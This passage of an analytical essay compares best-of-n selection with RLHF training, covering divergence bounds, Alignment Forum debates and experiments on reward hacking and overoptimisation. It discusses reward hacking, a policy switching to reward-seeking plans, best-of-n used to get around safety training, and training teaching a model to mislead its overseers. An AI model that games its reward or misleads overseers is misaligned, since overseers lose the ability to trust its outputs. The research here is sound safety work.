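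Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios. For an order α above 1 it is

(1/(α − 1)) · log of the average of (density ratio)^(α − 1),

with the average taken over the policy's responses. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the log of the largest density ratio. The one-in-a-million harm shows how much the order matters. If we limit the order-2 divergence to the value best-of-64 has, about 3.5 nats, the harm rate can't exceed 0.57 per cent. At order 10 the corresponding limit is 0.013 per cent, close to the 0.0064 per cent that best-of-64 guarantees.

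Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. This result covers best-of-n because its Rényi divergence never exceeds log n. If the chance of a reward above t falls as e^(−√t), the limit on best-of-n's average reward grows roughly as (log n)², which is slow but not negligible. These theorems limit only the proxy reward, so they rule out runaway scores but don't show that the responses are useful.

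KL and Rényi penalties were compared by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. To create heavy tails, a reward model's scores were raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their sign, and a stronger reward model judged the results. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. A similar difference appeared when the policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that fooled a reward model. However, the penalty coefficient was the same throughout. For a given policy, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty.

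### Close to an imitator, far from the people

All these guarantees compare a policy with its base model, which is usually trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to such a model may not keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes the divergence small when averaged over what the people it imitates do. Suppose the imitator matches them except that it takes some action once in a thousand times that they never take. The people's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

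New situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it on everything seen so far but predicts a switch to a reward-seeking plan after some event that has never happened before. Because both fit the past data equally well, the imitator must give the second at least 2^(−L) times the weight of the first, where L is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch. Once the event occurs, a policy can follow the plan from then on while diverging from the imitator by at most L bits in total, or about 0.69·L nats.

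More training data barely helps, because simple events with no precedent keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. How worrying this is depends on L, since the extra program needs a search procedure and a description of both the reward and the event. If that took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. A single use of best-of-n can't come close to that, but an agent could easily accumulate it over a long period if nothing limited its total divergence.

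Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with much smaller budgets. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the base and the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. They set a hard limit on divergence from the base, 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of using a penalty.

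With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the base model was also more likely to produce them. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. An automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the base model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89 per cent of the time.

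Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept silent like this. If they are right, the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from human behaviour. They had no way to measure this, but their guess seems reasonable.

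Best-of-n would be harder to push into this pattern. If the base fell into mutual silence once in 22,000 conversations, best-of-64 would do so in at most 0.3 per cent of them. But the bound is relative to the imitator, so best-of-64 could still make the imitator's own mistakes, as well as those it copies from people, up to 64 times as often.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. The n-times bound would also carry over, because each draw would contain a given action no more often than the person would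 take it. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, so the proposal remains theoretical.

### Where n times is too much

The bound offers little protection against harms that the base produces often. If 5 per cent of the base's answers to a medical question are dangerous and the reward model scores them highest, best-of-64 returns a dangerous answer 96 per cent of the time. An attacker can exploit this by drawing many responses and keeping the most harmful, and Beirami and colleagues cite two studies that use best-of-n to get around a model's safety training. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so even if the average rate of harm is low, the rate can still be high on a prompt that someone has chosen because the base handles it badly.

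Harms spread over many different responses are easy to underestimate. A billion harmful responses, each with a probability of one in a trillion, have a total probability of one in a thousand, which best-of-64 can raise to 6 per cent. A developer therefore has to estimate the total probability of harm. If none of N responses sampled from the base is harmful, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the total is below about 3/N.

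Heavy use makes the requirement stricter. A service that answers a million queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million harm about once a day with the base and up to 64 times a day with best-of-64. To keep the expected number below one a day, the base's rate must be below one in 64 million. Establishing that by testing would take about 190 million responses with no harmful ones. At the earlier price of half a cent each, generating them would cost about $960,000, and all of them would still need reliable checking.

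The factor of n compounds with repeated selection. After k perfect rounds of training on best-of-n output, it becomes nᵏ, so three rounds with n at 64 could raise a one-in-a-million harm to 23 per cent. If an agent instead selects among 64 candidates at every step, a particular sequence of 20 actions could become 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, times as likely, even though no single action becomes more than 64 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that makes 64 complete attempts in isolation and picks one keeps the factor at 64, but it may well fail on a long task such as the 20-step one.

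## At equal reward, is selecting safer than training?

The n-times bound limits how common a harmful response can become, but it leaves open whether selected responses are better than a trained policy's responses with the same proxy score. Researchers debated this in December 2022 in the comments on a post by Buck Shlegeris (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Shlegeris had written that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering for getting a model to use its abilities helpfully.

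### Does training break useful correlations?

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, replied that human feedback is systematically wrong, because people approve of an impressive fabrication more readily than of "I don't know". In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned tends to go with being well reasoned, and a model trained to predict text keeps some of that correlation. He argued that reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by directly increasing whatever people reward, while filtering finished responses preserves it, so responses that pass the filter are more likely to have the quality people thought they were choosing. Dalrymple called the failure he expected from training "causal Goodhart", in which acting directly on a measure raises it without raising the quality that used to accompany it.

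Shlegeris accepted the first two steps but was unsure about the rest. With a KL penalty, the training target is the reward-tilted distribution, which only reweights the base model's responses by their scores. He saw no general reason why this should break more correlations than best-of-n does.

We can make his reply exact. Best-of-n and the reward-tilted distribution both keep the base model's relative probability for any two responses with the same proxy score. So at any given score, the average true reward is the same under both methods as under the base model. The methods can differ only in how often they produce each score. If average true reward rises linearly with proxy score, the two methods have the same average true reward whenever they have the same average proxy score.

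If the relation isn't a straight line, the spread of scores matters. Suppose the base model's scores follow a bell curve. Best-of-64 raises the average by 2.34 standard deviations, and so does a reward-tilted distribution with a suitable β. The tilted scores keep the base's full spread, while best-of-64's scores have less than half of it. About 4.8 per cent of the tilted responses score more than 4 standard deviations above the base's average, compared with 0.2 per cent for best-of-64. If the reward model is reliable up to that point and worthless beyond it, penalised training that reached its optimum, the tilted distribution, would produce responses beyond that point 24 times as often as best-of-64 at the same average score.

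Shlegeris later clarified that he did not think the two methods gave the same results. He meant that nobody could tell which would do worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how the overseer's score and the true value vary together.

### Three modules competing for control

Sam Marks answered with an example that he had worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model has three modules. Module A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries to be true without affecting persuasiveness, and C tries to be persuasive without affecting truth. Their outputs a, b and c each follow a bell curve, and the model combines them with weights α, β and γ that add up to one (β here is a weight, not a penalty):

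truth T = αa + βb, persuasiveness P = αa + γc.

The developer can measure only persuasiveness. Because A contributes to both scores, a more persuasive response is also truer on average. Writing μ for each module's average output and σ for its standard deviation, the average truth of responses with persuasiveness p is

αμ_A + βμ_B + (p − αμ_A − γμ_C) / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²).

This rises linearly with p, so filtering for persuasiveness also improves truth. But if training can change only the three weights, average persuasiveness is αμ_A + γμ_C, and without a penalty the best policy puts all the weight on whichever of A and C has the higher average.

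Suppose the base model gives the modules equal weight, every standard deviation is 1, and the averages are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truth | Divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.6 nats |
| Reward-tilted distribution | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.3 nats |
| Trained, with 98% of the weight on C and 1% each on A and B | 1.97 | 0.02 | 10.5 nats |

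At nearly equal persuasiveness, the trained policy is far less truthful than best-of-36 and four times as far from the base.

The result depends on the averages chosen. If A averages 2 and C averages 1, training puts its weight on A and reaches a truth score of 2, while filtering to the same persuasiveness reaches only 1.5. If C averages 4 instead, training again results in less truthful responses than filtering, but a filter would have to keep only about one response in 2.7 million to match training's persuasiveness. Marks himself pointed out that filtering can be uncompetitive in this way.

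Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied that the example depends on a limit on what the model can do. The model's weights must add up to one, so it has to give up truth to gain persuasiveness and cannot produce the distribution that filtering produces. The reward-tilted row in the table is where penalised training would end if the model could represent that distribution. Christiano argued that with a KL penalty, only a capability limit can cause this kind of mismatch. Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, although the two methods looked quite similar to him in practice.

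Marks thought the sum of the weights mattered less than the fixed form of the model, which could not match the reweighted distribution with any weights. He also doubted that a real network would learn that distribution very well. He doubted that the example explained much about ordinary overoptimisation, because best-of-n overoptimises in experiments but never does in his example.

Christiano's reply has probably become less reassuring since 2022, because many RLVR recipes no longer include the penalty. For those recipes, the answer depends on what gradient descent does to the model, which the algebra does not determine.

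In the thread, Erik Jenner made the same point without referring to modules. Suppose a response's score X and quality Y are normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Picking the response with the highest X out of 1,000 raises X by 3.24 on average and Y by 1.62. A change to the model's parameters could instead raise the average of X by 3.24 without changing the average of Y. The divergence from the base model is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 7.0 nats for the parameter change, so watching the divergence would barely help a developer tell which policy had improved quality. Jenner was unsure what changes RLHF actually makes, and claimed only that training can break correlations in a way that selection doesn't.

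### Has anyone filtered hard enough to find out?

Jenner also suspected that filtering seems safer because people rarely filter strongly enough to match a fine-tuned model's ratings. Strong filtering can destroy correlations too. For example, if very simple answers look best to people but tend to be false, the highest-rated answers will be bad however the developer finds them.

Dalrymple was less worried about extremes because he expected some answers to be both as useful and as well approved as possible. Rohin Shah, another researcher, expected extremes to be more of a problem for selection than for training. Training can change how a model produces its answers, whereas selection has to find ever more unusual samples from the same model.

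Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, wrote that reinforcement learning "finds sentences with cross entropy of 30+ nats" relative to the base "all the time", while "you'll never do Best-of-exp(30)", which would take about ten trillion samples. The remark makes sense if "cross entropy" means the log ratio between the trained policy and the base. He can't have meant the term quite literally, because a sentence's cross entropy is minus the log of its base probability, and an ordinary 100-token answer from the base itself could easily reach 100 nats. Chan added that best-of-exp(30) would not clearly be safe either.

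Chan also gave an example in which penalised training does much worse than filtering. The example has a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. A filter that keeps only sentences with rewards above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 tries, and otherwise returns sentences with an average reward of 99.5.

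The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the adversarial sentence's probability by roughly exp(100,000/β). β has to be about 22,000 to keep that sentence as rare as the filter does. At that strength the penalty outweighs the ordinary rewards, so the average reward for normal sentences rises only from 50 to 50.04. With β at 1, which would raise the average for normal sentences to about 99, the policy returns the adversarial sentence practically every time. As Chan noted, the developer can avoid this problem by clipping such errors. If rewards are capped at 100, the adversarial sentence scores no higher than the best normal one. Real training would also have to sample the adversarial sentence before it could learn to repeat it.

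Best-of-n resists this error because it uses only the order of the scores. A sentence that scores 99,900 points above the rest is no more likely to be chosen than one that scores a hundredth of a point above them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one for RLHF. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If a reward model ranks responses perfectly but gives them nearly identical scores, best-of-n works just as well, but an unnormalised training update gets very little signal.

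### Best-of-n overoptimises at small n

Nobody needs ten trillion samples to make selection go wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee for best-of-n that first improves and then deteriorates as n grows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base's responses, R the highest possible reward, and C the average density ratio of some good policy that the developer would like to match. (The log of C is that policy's order-2 Rényi divergence from the base.) Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the good policy's true reward by at most

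R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε.

The first term shrinks as n rises because the batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the target policy's. The second term grows because, by the n-times bound, the mean squared error over selected responses can be as high as n·ε², which allows an average error of up to √n·ε. For a reward model with an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 4, 0.4 at n = 64, and 1 at n = 400, where the guarantee has no value because the limit spans the whole scale.

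Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow with √n·ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n's worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shrinks as ε. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, the loss is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response the probability

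π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Their program draws n responses to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights grow in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially, so a single enormous score has less influence. In Chan's example, with λ at 50, this rule would return the adversarial sentence 0.8 per cent of the time and normal sentences averaging 83. The filter does better on both counts, but penalised training has no setting that comes close.

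The largest density ratio depends on β rather than n, so extra samples only bring the output closer to the same target. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large n. Huang and colleagues used the OASST reward model to select answers from several base models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. As n grew, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

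*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which selecting on an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. A short calculation shows where the decline begins. The winner's quantile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and differentiating the average true reward with respect to n gives

slope = covariance between true reward and log u, across the winning responses.

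Drawing more samples improves the selected response only while higher scores still indicate better quality among the top-scoring responses. This bears on the last step of Dalrymple's argument. Selection preserves the relation between score and quality at every score, but as the number of samples grows, best-of-n tends to select higher-scoring responses. Score and quality may not be positively correlated among those responses, even if they are across all of the base model's responses.

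Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a tuning method that uses known true rewards to find where selection should stop. They also suggest drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the resulting outputs very closely follow the reward-tilted distribution. Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n offers similar protection.

### How much accuracy is lost

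Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the losses on GSM8K with newer models in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. For three small models, they stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems. They selected among the answers with either OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, or a newer one from Skywork with 1.7 billion. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single answer. The middle column comes from the average gain of one of the paper's rules for choosing n, so the true peak is at least that high.

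| Base model | OASST, n = 256 | OASST, best smaller n | Skywork, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | at least +4.8 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | at least +0.3 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | 0 (the best n is 1) | +3.1 |

By the usual formula, best-of-256 is at most 4.5 nats from the base, well within the acceptable range. With OASST, all three models did worse at 256 samples than at some smaller number, and for Qwen any selection lowered accuracy. The losses were small, though, at about 8 to 20 problems out of 1,319 compared with the best known n. Changing the reward model made far more difference than changing n.

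The same paper includes an artificial case with a much larger loss. The base chooses among 24 possible actions, and eight poor ones make up 4 per cent of its output. The score function overrates these eight by 0.65 on a scale where good actions are worth about 0.7. The average true reward is 0.68 for the base, peaks at 0.75 with n = 8, at most 1.2 nats from the base, and falls to 0.29 at n = 256. So moving a few nats from the base is enough for a serious failure if the score function's errors are concentrated in rare responses.

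The selection score kept rising in these experiments while accuracy fell, so a developer can't use the score to find where accuracy peaks. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true accuracy at each n from stored data in which the correctness of only one answer per problem is known. Their cautious rule keeps n = 1 unless the data give confidence that a larger n would do better. With Qwen and OASST, choosing the n with the highest estimated accuracy did harm in 73 per cent of trials, and the cautious rule cut this to 14 per cent. When the reward model is good, the cautious rule gives up some of the possible improvement. With Gemma and Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, while always using 256 samples gained 23.7.

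Another remedy is to rely on the base model's own confidence when the reward model is poor. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, sample from

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp(β·r(y)),

where β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. Raising α sharpens the base, as in power sampling, and raising β gives the reward model more influence. They set both numbers using 200 examples with known true rewards.

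To test this, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answer multiple-choice science questions, and paired it with an artificial reward model whose error rate they chose. The base answered 63.4 per cent correctly, or 66.1 per cent when it always picked its most likely answer. Following the reward model alone gives the reward model's accuracy, however low. The calibrated mixture fell back towards the base's accuracy as the reward model got worse. Once the reward model was right less than 40 per cent of the time, roughly the accuracy of guessing, the best β became negative, because a high score was then evidence against an answer.

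They also selected GSM8K answers by combining the confidence of four small language models, and compared this with the most successful version of best-of-n, averaging over 20 to 200 samples. Picking the answer with the highest combined score was 1.4 to 3.4 points more accurate for three of the four models that generated the answers. It was 0.2 points less accurate for Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four. The experiments are small, and all the calibrated remedies need some true rewards, which are easier to get for school mathematics than for honest advice.

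### Less pressure, different pressure, or unchanged weights

People who call selection safer may mean that it applies less pressure to the reward model, that it applies a different kind of pressure, or that it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The evidence for these claims is quite uneven.

Selection with a practical n often does apply less pressure than training. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared an early checkpoint with later ones from the same training run on writing programs that draw pictures. Extrapolating from its curves, the paper estimated that the early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to catch up, or about 13 to 17 nats. (Both checkpoints were given the same n, so matching a single answer from the later one should take fewer samples.) But the lower pressure comes with lower reward, so any safety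 it brings is not an advantage at equal reward, and a developer could get some of that safety by stopping training early. Even with a practical n, the pressure can be high enough to do harm, as the GSM8K results show.

The claim that selection and training apply different pressure has better support. Unlike best-of-n, training is sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores and can change how the model produces its responses. These differences can be proved, but they don't all favour selection. In Marks's example, the result depended on which module was most persuasive.

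The experimental evidence is weaker. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold rewards were broadly similar, though the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger early on for reinforcement learning. Dalrymple objected that their gold reward corresponds to a person's quick approval, whereas he was worried about how such approval differs from what a research group would conclude after unlimited deliberation. The newer GSM8K experiments use a true reward, but they compare selection rules only with one another, not with a trained policy.

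A direct test would compare best-of-64 sampling with a policy trained from the same base on the same reward model. If the base model's proxy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-64 raises the average by about 2.34 standard deviations, so training would stop at the same gain. Experts would then check both sets of responses carefully, and any difference in quality would come from how the score was raised rather than how much. A second training run with a KL penalty would help show whether the penalty protects the correlations, as Shlegeris's argument suggests it should.

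The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that selection leaves the weights unchanged, which is true by definition. A developer can therefore drop a flawed reward model at the next query, and selection on mathematics questions can't cause forgetting elsewhere. Training, by contrast, could teach a model a general habit of misleading its overseers, which would carry over to prompts where nobody scores the answers.

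Selection still favours misleading answers whenever the overseer does, provided the base model sometimes writes them. Its advantage is that each choice affects only one answer and the model learns nothing from it. None of the experiments described here measures how much harm this prevents. The advantage disappears if the developer trains the model on the selected answers. It also doesn't extend to earlier training, and the base model may already have gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

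Shlegeris's original post also gives a reason training might be safer. He argued that RLHF draws out more of a model's abilities than prompt engineering does, so a developer who needs a certain level of performance can get it from a less capable model. The same reasoning applies to selection when the necessary n is too large, because a developer who refused to train would need a more capable base model, which might be more dangerous in other ways. Dalrymple wrote out a version of this argument in seven steps and doubted several of its premises, including the assumption that a model needs more ability to turn against its developers than to do the work they want from it. Shah replied that the argument didn't need that assumption.
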